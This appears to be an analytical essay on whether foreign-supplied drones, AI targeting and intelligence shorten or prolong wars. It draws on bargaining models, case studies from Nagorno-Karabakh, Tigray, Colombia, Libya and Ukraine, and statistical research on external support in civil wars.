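A government can learn the same thing by fighting, only more slowly. In a variant of Fearon and Laitin's model, a government does not know at first how hard it will be to wipe out the rebels. The longer they survive, the more it believes it cannot, and in time it may offer to share power. Good surveillance could, in principle, spare both sides some of those years of fighting.

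The weak point in this argument is that a supplier usually improves only one side's intelligence. Suppose A's new surveillance shows that B has run out of reserves, and A raises its estimate of its chance of winning from 0.68 to 0.78. B does not know what A has seen, so it still puts A's chance at 0.62. A now wants 73 and B will concede only 67, so they can no longer reach a deal. A could show B the pictures, but it has the usual reason to keep its strengths secret. Surveillance also reveals tanks and trenches more easily than a government's willingness to go on losing soldiers, which is often what the two sides disagree about. In Ukraine, both armies had drones over the front almost constantly by 2023, and the war was still going on in 2025.

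### Azerbaijan, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan whose population was mostly Armenian. Fearon and Laitin's sample includes the first war over it, which the Armenians won in the 1990s with help from Armenia and Russia. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan reversed most of that result in 44 days.

Turkish TB2 drones, whose operators watch video and drop laser-guided bombs, destroyed Armenian tanks, guns and air defences. So did Israeli Harops, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. Azerbaijan also flew old unmanned biplanes towards the front so that Armenian air-defence crews would fire at them and reveal their own positions. The Armenian systems were mostly of Soviet design and worked poorly against small, slow aircraft. People chose most of the targets, so the case involved very little AI and is evidence about drones and tactics.

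Azerbaijan had other advantages besides drones. Its oil revenue had paid for a far larger army, Turkey gave advice and political backing, and Russia, Armenia's ally, did not fight. The ceasefire came after Azerbaijani infantry had climbed through wooded hills and captured Shusha, the town above the regional capital. The drones probably did more to make the victory lopsided than to make it quick, since wars between states are often short. According to Fearon and Laitin, the median war between states since 1945 lasted less than three months, compared with about seven years for civil wars.

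About 7,000 soldiers died in those 44 days, and the ceasefire did not settle the dispute. Azerbaijan blocked the only road from Armenia for months, then seized the rest of the region in a one-day offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled.

The two governments have since come close to a formal peace. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said in July that the treaty could be signed as soon as Armenia removed territorial claims from its constitution (Ashirov 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately after constitutional changes*). Armenia published a draft of a new constitution on 23 November (Papachristou 2026, *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). So the advantage did lead towards a settlement, but only after Azerbaijan had taken everything the two sides had fought over.

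### Tigray, 2020 to 2022

The Tigray war set Ethiopia's federal government, supported by Eritrean troops, against the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had dominated Ethiopian politics from 1991 to 2018. *Deadly Skies* (Zelalem, 2025) traces the use of foreign drones in the war. American diplomats told the *New York Times* that Emirati pilots were already flying drone strikes in November 2020, the month the war began. The government gained ground quickly, but the TPLF retreated to the mountains, recruited more fighters and fought back. By late 2021 its forces were within 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa, and embassies were evacuating their citizens.

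Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed refused to settle and obtained more drones from Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Iran and China. The drones attacked trucks carrying Tigrayan supplies south, largely along a single paved road, while ground troops counter-attacked. By December the TPLF was back in Tigray. Zelalem thinks that Addis Ababa would almost certainly have fallen without the drones.

If that is right, this one-sided support may well have prolonged the war. A rebel victory in late 2021 could have ended it, as one had ended the previous civil war in 1991, although the winners might have gone on to fight one another. Instead the drones rescued the losing side, and Zelalem argues that this success probably convinced officials that they could still win outright. The government sent its army back into Tigray in August 2022. Research by PRIO puts combat deaths in Ethiopia that year at more than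 100,000, most of them after the August offensive.

Both sides signed the Pretoria agreement in November 2022, when the Tigrayan capital, Mekelle, seemed surrounded. That fits the idea that a weaker side settles when it sees defeat coming, but the government also had reasons to settle. Its losses were huge, the economy was in ruins, and drones had not dislodged the TPLF from the mountains. It had learned through terrible loss of life that it could not easily finish the war. African Union mediators estimate that the war killed 600,000 people. Researchers at Ghent University put civilian deaths alone at 500,000, including those from famine and the collapse of health services, according to ABC News' *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters peace deal that ended 2022 war* (2026). Drone strikes caused only a small part of these deaths.

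### Colombia before the 2016 peace

Colombia's government had been fighting the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, since 1964. From 2000 the United States paid for helicopters, training and intelligence under Plan Colombia. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that a covert CIA programme had also helped Colombian forces find and kill FARC leaders. The National Security Agency intercepted the guerrillas' communications, and the CIA supplied kits that turn ordinary 500-pound bombs into GPS-guided ones.

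The FARC's leaders had lived fairly safely in jungle camps, which aircraft could rarely find and usually missed. Between 2007 and 2011 Colombian forces killed several of the most senior. Thousands of fighters deserted, and the FARC shrank from nearly 20,000 around 2000 to perhaps 8,000 when peace talks opened in 2012. At first the CIA could block strikes it disapproved of, because it kept the encryption key that the bombs needed to read the satellite signal. It gave Colombia the key in 2010. The case concerns intelligence and precision weapons and predates today's AI targeting, but software that sorts intercepts and images would do much the same job.

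Colombia best supports, of the three cases, the view that a clear shift in power brings the weaker side to negotiate. Even so, twelve years passed between the start of Plan Colombia and the talks, and another four before the agreement. Colombia meanwhile enlarged its professional army and raised taxes to pay for it, and Venezuela and Cuba encouraged the FARC to negotiate. President Juan Manuel Santos offered land reform, guaranteed seats in Congress and lighter sentences for those who confessed, so the FARC got terms well short of surrender.

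During the military campaign that brought the FARC to that point, soldiers also killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. The peace agreement's tribunal found at least 6,402 such killings between 2002 and 2008. Commanders had rewarded high body counts, and guided bombs neither caused nor prevented that policy.

Most of the FARC disarmed in 2017, and its former leaders formed a political party. Gunmen have since killed hundreds of its former fighters, the very danger that makes rebels reluctant to give up their weapons. Dissident factions and another guerrilla army, the ELN, have fought over territory that the FARC left. In January 2025 their fighting near the Venezuelan border drove more than 50,000 people from their homes. The peace with the FARC has largely held, but many Colombians in these areas still live amid fighting.

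### When the other side finds a supplier

Anderson's work on competitive intervention suggests the objection that a one-sided advantage lasts only until a rival state helps the other side.

Defenders of one-sided support can answer that rivals are often slow to match it. American Stingers reached the mujahideen in 1986, almost seven years after the Soviet invasion. Armenia bought new weapons from France and India, but only after it had lost the 2020 war. Some warring parties never find an adequate supplier. Zelalem notes that rebels have little access to the international drone market or to missiles that could shoot drones down, and no state gave the FARC air defences that could stop the bombing.

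This answer is weaker for AI than for missiles. A foreign company can open an account for an army in days, and a foreign agency can start sending coordinates as soon as its government agrees. The army still has to learn to use the AI and the coordinates, but suppliers don't have to smuggle anything across a border. A recipient of AI support may therefore have months rather than years to turn its advantage into a victory or a settlement.

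A signed peace doesn't remove the problem either. In September 2026 war returned to Tigray, less than four years after the Pretoria agreement. Eritrea fought against the TPLF in the first war, but Kjetil Tronvoll, a Norwegian scholar of Ethiopia quoted by ABC News, says it now backs the Tigrayans and that their supply lines run through it. Eritrea denies supporting them (AP, 2026, *Ethiopian commander reports drone strikes in Tigray as markets reopen in regional capital*).

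The federal side still had its drones, and used them against TPLF positions in the days before the TPLF attacked on 23 September. ABC News' *Opposition fighters in northern Ethiopia's Tigray withdraw from regional capital* (2026) reported that by 4 October the TPLF had left Mekelle and federal troops had entered. The government had also taken Mekelle in November 2020, but that war lasted two more years. Africa Confidential's *TPLF loses Mekelle, mountain war begins* (2026) warned that the TPLF and Eritrean soldiers could again inflict serious losses on the federal army in the highlands.

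## The case that AI matters less than politics and skill

Sceptics accept that foreign drones and software can win battles, but think a war's length depends mainly on what the two sides want and how well their armies fight. They see Tigray as typical. When war returned there in 2026, the TPLF still had the mountains, despite the Ethiopian government's drones. If the sceptics are right, adding AI to a supplier's package should change little. But most of their evidence concerns drones, most of which used little or no AI.

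### What a drone needs around it

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) dispute three common beliefs about drones: that they slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that they are cheap enough to let weak armies catch up with strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They argue that air warfare since at least the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding. Aircraft must stay hidden long enough to strike, air defences must find them first, and both sides keep adapting. Drones are part of this contest because a capable enemy can jam them or shoot them down. To survive, they need expensive supporting equipment and highly trained people.

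They tested this on western Libya in 2019–20, Syria in 2011–21 and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, where the quality of air defences, jammers and crews varied widely. None of the three cases supported the idea of a drone revolution. Skilled personnel, jamming and air defence mattered more than public debate had acknowledged.

Libya shows the mechanism well because the same model of drone failed there and then succeeded. The Government of National Accord in Tripoli flew Turkish TB2s against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles, a gift from the United Arab Emirates, easily shot them down. Turkey had supplied a jamming system called Koral by October 2019. After an agreement that November, it sent frigates with anti-aircraft missiles, ground-based air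 defences, and advisers who taught the government's officers to plan operations in phases. From March 2020 the TB2s helped drive Haftar's troops, who had no training against such weapons, away from Tripoli. Russian-made jets then arrived on Haftar's side, along with Pantsirs that Russian contractors operated, and the front stopped moving again.

The Panel called Turkey's technology decisive, so the case hardly shows that suppliers don't matter. Calcara and colleagues advise that a regional or great power can rebalance a drone-heavy war by giving its ally air defences, jammers and skilled people, which agrees with Anderson's account of rival suppliers. Their study also covers only large, long-endurance drones, not the small attack drones with terminal guidance that both armies now fly in Ukraine.

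In allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, Brendon Cannon, a professor at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, draws on research with Ash Rossiter and finds that drones rarely bring victory in sub-Saharan Africa. The TB2 drone's range of roughly 300 kilometres was enough in the Caucasus, but in 2022 Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about that far, from near Addis Ababa to Bahir Dar, to reach targets in Tigray. Sandstorms in the Sahel impair the cameras, forest hides people in central Africa, and cloud may force drones to fly low enough for rifles to hit them. ADF's *Military Drones Face Barriers in Africa* (2025) also lists a shortage of trained operators and communications towers. In 2023 Burkina Faso lost one of its five TB2s in a crash, and a Nigerian strike on a wrong grid reference killed about 85 civilians.

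AI would help with only part of a drone operation. It might pick out a truck that a tired operator misses, but it can't repair an aircraft or build a relay mast, and a drone given the wrong grid reference will hit the wrong place even if its guidance is perfect.

The hardest case for the sceptics to explain is the end of 2021, when drones may have saved Ethiopia's government. But conditions then were unusually good for drones. The TPLF had none and relied on one paved road, which about a dozen drones patrolled at a time. Cannon expects such advantages to shrink as armed groups acquire drones and states such as Rwanda and Kenya buy better air defences.

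### What the two sides want

An army that uses drones well still has to turn its strikes into a political result. Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, argues that drones cannot take or hold ground, seal borders or protect a population.

In Ukraine the stalemate came before the mass use of drones. Ukraine's 2023 offensive stalled and artillery shells ran short, and in December President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. This counts against Schwartz and colleagues' view that drones freeze front lines, at least as an explanation of how this front froze. Drones may still help keep it frozen. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, predicted that drones would not determine who won, and the war was still going on in September 2026. Russia had set out to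 replace Ukraine's government, and Ukraine was fighting to survive as a state. Better drones change each side's chances of winning and how much it loses by fighting, but they give neither side a reason to trust the other's promises in a settlement.

Yemen's Houthi movement got more from its drones because its enemy had less at stake. The drones relied on Iranian parts. Between 2015 and 2022 the Houthis made about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks and more than 350 drone strikes, many of them deep inside Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia, which had intervened by choice and could stop without risking its existence, agreed to a truce in 2022. Some scholars conclude that both camps in the drone debate are partly right. They see drones as one weapon among many when two industrial armies fight for high stakes, but think drones can decide a civil war or an intervention in which one side has few defences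 or cares less about the outcome. That seems to fit the cases better than either extreme, and it means foreign supply could well matter in poor countries.

### How to tell whether a system used AI

Almost all of this evidence is about drones, which don't necessarily use AI. Some fly to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any enemy radar that is transmitting, so it finds targets without a human or machine learning. Maven, by contrast, uses AI to propose targets but leaves the decision to an officer.

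Whether a weapon is autonomous is therefore a separate question from whether it uses AI. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The most common definition, from a 2023 Pentagon directive, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

Showing that a supplier's AI affected a war requires evidence that the delivered system had software that recognised, tracked or ranked targets, that the recipient used this software in strikes, and that the strikes went differently because of it. The usual evidence seldom establishes all three.

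| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's brochure | What the maker says the product can do | Whether the delivered version can do it |
| Wreckage with a camera and processor | That the drone could have run recognition software | Whether anyone had installed it and switched it on |
| Software and logs from a captured drone | Which functions ran, and when | Whether a person had already chosen the target |
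| Recordings of radio signals | Whether a link existed during the attack | Whether a drone without a link was recognising targets or flying a preset course |
| Interviews with crews | How they normally use the system | What happened in a particular strike |

Most of these checks would also miss any AI that a foreign agency runs at home before it sends coordinates.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The UN Panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newspapers then reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the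 first time.

The transfer itself is well documented. The Panel listed it as a Turkish violation of the embargo, and Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that the drone had flown in Libya multiple times (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). Its maker, STM, advertised machine-learning software that could pick out vehicles and people.

The Panel described how the weapons were programmed but did not identify a strike in which one of them chose a target with no operator connected, so any claim that one did is inference. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an analysis by the journalist James Vincent that makes this point. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist quoted there, thinks the Panel "heavily implies" that the AI was in use. Another, Jack McDonald of King's College London, says that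 the drone could be used autonomously but that nobody knows whether it was. He notes that howitzers and long-range missiles were also firing in the same fighting.

The Panel worked mostly at a distance because of the war and the pandemic. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* casts doubt on whether the Panel could establish the drones' autonomy without recording their radio signals.

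The Turkish side denied the claim. Al-Monitor's sources said that the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied autonomous attacks but conceded, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, that Turkey could field the capability. Turkish officials had obvious reasons to deny such attacks, as STM did to exaggerate in its advertising. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is sceptical of both the denials and the advertising. It argues that the drones could probably pick out moving objects but could not set priorities or apply the law, placing them somewhere between a guided missile and a "killer robot".

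Later writers have dropped the doubt about whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Panel for one of the first documented cases of weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and dates it to 2021 instead of 2020. Even if the Kargu-2 chose its own targets, it was a small part of an offensive that also included frigates, artillery, jamming and Turkish advisers, so the case is weak evidence that AI changed the course of the war.

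Claims of "algorithmic targeting" in Sudan also call for caution. Both armies have foreign drones, and strikes have hit markets, hospitals and power stations far from the front. But a TB2 crew can choose a target by watching video, and a long-range attack drone can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The number and accuracy of the strikes therefore do not establish that AI chose the targets. Foreign analysts may plausibly use AI on the images behind some strikes, since such tools are now common, but this remains an assumption without software, logs or testimony from the people involved.

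### Software in place of skill

The best reply to the sceptics is that skill does matter, but a supplier can now deliver some of it as software. Learning to fly a fast drone by hand into a moving vehicle takes weeks of practice, and terminal guidance steers the drone for the last few seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, describes Ukrainian modules that consist of a small chip with software, sometimes with a camera, and fit many kinds of drone. Turkey had to send advisers to Libya, but a supplier of such modules could send chips instead.

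According to Bondar's figures, which Breaking Defense (2025) also reported, ordinary drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones that navigate autonomously do so about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. A unit needs six or seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, and one or two at 75 per cent. The figures come from wartime experience, not a controlled trial, and the best crews may have received the software first.

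A smaller test involved the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that steers a drone through the last 400 to 500 metres of its flight. All of the first ten launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*. Ten launches are too few to establish the hit rate precisely, since a module that hit three times out of four would still hit all ten in about one in eighteen such tests. But a module with a true hit rate of 20 per cent would be very unlikely to produce that result.

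Use has since grown far beyond tests. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for drones that strike further behind the front. Janes (2026) reported that in three months Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Janes report is much better evidence of foreign AI in combat than anything from Libya, although it relies on one unnamed defence source and does not give a hit rate.

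A soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on rough ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, said in the same article that Russia had done better with fibre optics. Fibre-optic drones unroll a thin cable behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* reported in September 2026 that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

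The enemy also adapts. Ukraine's FP-1, a mainstay of its long-range strikes on Russia, had a long, steep decline in effectiveness before its makers saw signs of recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (2026). A hit rate measured one year may not hold the next. Terminal guidance helps most against an enemy with good jammers, so a government fighting lightly armed insurgents would gain less from it than Ukraine does.

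Average hit rates cannot show whether the software replaces skill or mainly helps skilled pilots. Suppose experienced pilots used to hit with 30 per cent of their drones and new pilots with 10 per cent. If guidance raises these rates to 80 and 70, the new pilots have almost caught up, and the sceptics are wrong about this skill. If it raises them to 80 and 25, a recipient still needs good pilots. Ukrainian brigades got the modules at different times, so their records could show which is true and how many days of training a new pilot now needs. The gain would also have to last through a year or so of Russian countermeasures.

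That result would not refute the argument about politics. Refuting it would take a case in which a poorly trained army received AI targeting or guidance, without the air defences, jammers and advisers that Turkey sent to Libya, and then took and held ground or made a determined enemy accept terms. Azerbaijan's quick victory in 2020 is not such a case, because its drones used very little AI and its army was well trained.

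## What the statistics say about weapons, technology and intelligence

The wars in Libya and Azerbaijan cannot settle the dispute between the three views, because in both the drones came together with jammers, advisers or a larger army. Statistics on many wars can, in principle, separate the effects of each, though the existing statistics all cover older kinds of help. If AI from abroad works like money and guns, it should lengthen wars, since rebels who receive money and guns tend to fight longer. If it works like foreign troops, it may shorten them, at least when it goes to rebels. Sceptics would expect no large effect either way.

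### Money, guns and troops

Most studies of how foreign support affects the length of wars treat all support alike. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) separated it by type in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*. In their game-theoretic model, a government fighting foreign-backed rebels does not know how much the support adds to the rebels' fighting power. Money creates the most uncertainty because it is fungible, meaning that rebels can spend it on many things, such as rifles, recruits or bribes.

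A simple example shows how this doubt can prevent a settlement. A government and a rebel group dispute something worth 100, and fighting on costs each of them 15. The rebels know their own chance of winning, but the government does not. If the foreign help has a fairly clear effect, the government may know that the rebels' chance is either 0.35 or 0.45, with both equally likely. Rebels with the lower chance would then settle for 20, and rebels with the higher chance for 30.

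- If the government offers 30, the rebels always accept and it keeps 70.
- If it offers 20, weaker rebels accept and it keeps 80. Stronger rebels refuse, and it expects 55 − 15 = 40 from fighting on. The average is 60.

So the government offers 30 and the war ends. If the help is money, the rebels' chance of winning might be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.6. The average is still 0.4, but weaker rebels would accept 5, and stronger ones would want 45.

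- If the government offers 45, the rebels always accept and it keeps 55.
- If it offers 5, it keeps 95 when the rebels are weak and expects 40 − 15 = 25 when they are strong. The average is 60.

The government does better by gambling on the low offer, and half the time the war continues. The rebels are no stronger on average than before, and in every case there was a deal that suited both sides.

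Sawyer and colleagues found that civil wars were less likely to end when rebels received money or guns. Other types of support had no such effect or had the opposite one. Peace Science Digest's summary, *External Support and Civil War Termination*, reports that wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received money as when they received other help. Wars tended to be shorter when foreign troops fought for rebels and longer when they fought for governments.

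The result fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Money from abroad makes the war cheaper for the rebels, who may then be the ones refusing to settle. Suppliers may also prefer to fund wars they expect to drag on.

AI only partly fits this scheme. Shared targeting data are much less fungible than money, since rebels cannot use them to pay recruits. But the enemy does not know how many coordinates the supplier sends, how accurate they are, or whether more will come next month. In the model, this uncertainty keeps the war going, so AI could prolong wars as money does even without being fungible. However, the effects of targeting data show quickly. A government that has lost a dozen ammunition depots in a month can estimate what the rebels' new help is worth, whereas a secret bank transfer may leave no trace for a year. AI would resemble money only while the enemy stayed unsure,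 and there are no data on how long that is.

The effect of outside support may also depend on the rebels' aims. *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support* (Siegel 2018) covers support to rebels from 1975 to 2009 and separates groups that wanted to overthrow the government from groups that wanted to secede or gain autonomy. It counts troops, heavy weapons, military training and joint operations as high-intensity support, and money, light weapons and access to territory as low-intensity support. High-intensity support prolonged wars over the central government when the supplier was militarily stronger than that government. Low-intensity support prolonged separatist wars when the supplier and the government had roughly equal military strength.

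This is hard to reconcile with the finding that wars tend to be shorter when rebels receive troops, although Siegel's high-intensity category is much broader than troops. The results also depend heavily on how support is classified. Satellite coordinates cost the supplier about as little as a shipment of rifles, but a recipient with good missiles can use them to do as much damage as heavy weapons would. Support that helps an already strong rebel group hit vital targets tends to go with shorter wars, while support that helps rebels survive, such as sanctuary abroad, tends to go with longer ones. If that pattern applies to AI targeting, it would shorten a war when the recipient was strong, but the data provide little evidence about weak recipients.

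### Tanks, aircraft and helicopters

Much of the known AI support goes to governments, so research on governments' equipment may be a closer comparison. Mehltretter (2025) reviewed this research in *Governments' and rebel groups' armaments and their impact on civil conflict* and found no agreement on whether arms imports lengthen or shorten civil wars.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in 2009 that armies with many vehicles per soldier do badly against insurgents, because soldiers who patrol in armoured vehicles talk to fewer villagers and learn less about who the insurgents are. Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, separated ground equipment from air equipment. By Mehltretter's account, they found that wars were shorter where governments had a lot of both, because the two work better together.

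Both arguments are relevant to AI, though neither study measured it. Battlefield data fusion is meant to help ground and air forces work together, so it might strengthen the combination that Caverley and Sechser found effective. If Lyall and Wilson are right, an army that replaces conversations with local people with drone video risks losing information it needs, since a camera can show a man carrying a rifle but not whether his neighbours fear him.

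Matthew Moore found in 2012 that larger imports of major weapons were associated with longer civil wars. The study used a single observation for each war, so it could not track imports and fighting from year to year. The association may also reflect what economists call reverse causality, because long wars may attract suppliers and a government that expects a long war buys more weapons.

Mehltretter and Paul Thurner went further in work that forms part of Mehltretter's thesis. They took each pair of a government and a rebel group as a separate conflict, with new data for every year, and dealt with reverse causality by means of an instrumental variable. This is something that moves a government's imports but has no other connection to the war. They used imports of weapons that are irrelevant to civil wars (a submarine would be an obvious example). A government that buys many of these probably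 has money and willing suppliers, and for the same reasons it buys more tanks and aircraft, whatever the rebels are doing. The method has two steps:

1. Predict each government's relevant imports from its irrelevant ones, along with other known features of the country and the war. The part that this prediction misses may reflect the government's fears about the war.
2. Estimate the chance of the war ending with a Cox regression that includes both the actual imports and the missed part, so that the government's fears no longer distort the estimate for the weapons.

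One study found that major weapons can shorten wars, especially against weak rebels far from the capital, because aircraft and vehicles let the army reach them. Its method relies on submarine purchases, and it fails if whatever lets a government buy submarines, such as oil revenue, also affects the war directly. Still, this is the best evidence that equipment from abroad can end some wars sooner, and it concerns the kind of war Colombia fought against the FARC.

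Weapons also affect how many people die. Mehrl and Thurner (2020), in *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, studied governments' imports of small arms and major weapons and battle deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2011. Extra imports greatly increased deaths where the rebels were at least as strong as the government and fought open battles, but made no difference where the rebels were weak and avoided open combat. The result held when Mehrl and Thurner used instrumental variables for both kinds of weapon. The study doesn't cover civilians killed outside battle.

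Foreign help can also change how the two sides fight. *Does Warfare Matter* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) compares irregular civil wars, in which guerrillas avoid a stronger army, with conventional ones, which have front lines. Irregular wars last longer but kill fewer people in battle. In Libya in 2011, NATO's aircraft and other outside help let initially weaker rebels fight along a clear front line and eventually win. Foreign AI might help rebels in the same way. If a government received it instead, the rebels might scatter and hide, which would make the war longer but less deadly. The supplier could easily mistake the lower casualties for progress towards peace.

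Nauro Campos, Martin Gassebner and Tobias Korn studied attack helicopters, which both find and attack people on the ground. Their paper, *Bringing Peace from Above* (2018), is a draft they labelled preliminary. They counted the heavy weapons of more than 120 countries each year from 1989 to 2010. They classed each country in each year as being in peace, lingering conflict, armed conflict or civil war, and estimated how likely countries with different arsenals were to move from one category to another.

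Governments with more helicopters were more likely to see a conflict calm down, even at the same level of military spending. The effect was small. A typical difference in the number of helicopters (one standard deviation) raised the chance of moving directly from civil war to peace by almost 0.09 percentage points, about 4 per cent of the average chance. Rebels adapted by fighting in towns, where helicopter crews could not easily tell fighters from residents, and indiscriminate violence rose.

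A drone with AI targeting does a job similar to a helicopter's. But Campos and colleagues counted what governments owned, not what foreigners gave them, and a government that owns many helicopters usually also has pilots and mechanics.

### Where AI would fall in the Uppsala data

The Uppsala External Support Dataset, which covers conflicts active between 1975 and 2017, is the main source on types of foreign support. Meier and colleagues built it because earlier researchers lacked global data that tracked changes from year to year and included armed groups as well as states. Each row lists one supporter, one recipient, one opponent and one year. Ten yes-or-no columns show whether the supporter provided troops, access to infrastructure or joint operations, weapons, materiel and logistics, training and expertise, funding, intelligence, access to territory, other support, or support of an unknown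 type.

Since the data have no column for AI, the rules in Meier's codebook would scatter it over most of the existing ones:

| Form of AI support | Type under Uppsala's rules |
|---|---|
| A foreign agency analyses images with AI and sends pictures or coordinates | Intelligence |
| The recipient's officers use the supplier's satellites or communications directly | Access to infrastructure |
| A government donates surveillance drones with recognition software | Materiel and logistics |
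| A government donates attack drones with terminal guidance | Weapons |
| A government's specialists train crews or help to plan operations | Training and expertise |
| A government pays for weapons that the recipient gets elsewhere | Funding |
| Foreign crews fly the drones in combat | Troops |
| A company provides fusion or targeting software | Not recorded |
| A government sells drones to another government on normal commercial terms | Not recorded |

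The data leave out ordinary sales between governments, as well as companies such as Palantir. If Ethiopia paid the usual price for its Turkish drones in 2021, and Turkey's motive was mainly commercial, the drones that may have saved Addis Ababa would not count as Turkish support, though they would if Turkey had donated them. Sales to rebels always count, and so do transfers that break an arms embargo binding on the supplier. Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 to Libya would therefore have counted if the data had covered 2020.

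Uppsala also leaves out anyone who helps a supporter provide its support, because tracing them all would take more work than the project can manage. If one state shares satellite images with another, whose pilots then bomb rebels in a third country, Uppsala records only the state that sent the pilots. For AI, the omission may hide the most important participant, because few states have their own satellites and models, and those without them often use someone else's.

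Even when a transfer fits a column, the one or zero doesn't record its size. A government that sent a single satellite photograph gets the same mark for the year as one that sent a thousand sets of coordinates a day. Coalitions make the types of support even harder to tell apart. If any member of a coalition with a joint mandate sends combat troops, the coders mark every member with forces on the ground or in the air as sending troops, even one that only flies reconnaissance.

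The largest gap is in recent years. In 2026 UCDP's *Dataset Download Center* still offered external support data only up to 2017, while its main conflict data ran to 2025. Nearly everything that makes foreign AI worth studying happened in the missing years, in Libya, Tigray, Ukraine since 2022 and Sudan since 2023. A regression on the existing support data therefore covers only a period when terminal guidance hardly existed outside expensive missiles.

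### Intelligence on its own

Foreign AI often reaches a warring party as intelligence, but there seems to be no study of how shared intelligence affects the length of wars. Sawyer and colleagues come closest, because they name information as one type of support and found that types other than money and arms did not make wars less likely to end. That finding covers the other types as a group, so it doesn't show the effect of satellite images in particular. Han and Keskin combine all types of support, so they count a state that shares intelligence the same as one that sends an army.

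Intelligence sharing is hard to isolate because it rarely comes without other support. Meier and colleagues found that direct military intervention had become the main form of external support by the end of the period they studied, and a state that sends troops nearly always tells its partner where the enemy is. Intelligence sharing is also easy to hide, so the years recorded as having none must include some in which a foreign agency was sharing a lot.

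Mathematical models can partly substitute for statistics. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) uses equations from the First World War era for how two forces wear each other down. It distinguishes direct intervention, such as air strikes, which adds firepower, from intelligence, training and supplies, which make the recipient's existing forces more effective. If the recipient is Blue and its enemy is Red, the foreign firepower Blue needs to win equals Red's effectiveness on friendly ground times Red's share of popular support, minus Blue's effectiveness on hostile ground times Blue's share.

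If Red has the support of 60 per cent of the population and an effectiveness of 1, and Blue has 40 per cent and an effectiveness of 0.5, Blue needs outside firepower of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Foreign intelligence that doubles Blue's effectiveness halves that need to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But if Blue's effectiveness is only 0.1, doubling it reduces the need only from 0.56 to 0.52. In this model intelligence multiplies an army's existing strength, much as the sceptics would predict. However, the model contains no data and covers only wars in which one side has foreign help.

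The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s shows how differently the same type of support can work. Iraq invaded in September 1980, but by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven Iraqi troops out of most of the occupied land and was attacking towards Basra, Iraq's main southern city. The United States then began to give Iraq satellite intelligence. Howard Teicher, who had worked on the Middle East for the National Security Council, testified in 1995 that President Reagan had decided in 1982 not to let Iraq lose.

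The United States helped both sides in the Iran-Iraq War. In 1985 and 1986 it secretly sold Iran anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles and gave it some intelligence. The *New York Times* reported in January 1987 that American agencies had given both countries deliberately distorted information. Iraqi officials blamed misleading American intelligence for the loss of the Fao peninsula in February 1986. Whether or not they were right, the episode shows how much a recipient has to trust its supplier when it cannot check the images it receives.

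In the last year of the war, the help became much more detailed. The *New York Times* reported in 2002 that more than 60 officers of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had given Iraq information on Iranian deployments, plans for air strikes and assessments of bomb damage, although they knew that Iraq was using poison gas. Iraq retook Fao in less than two days in April 1988 and won several more battles that summer. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in July, and the fighting stopped in August.

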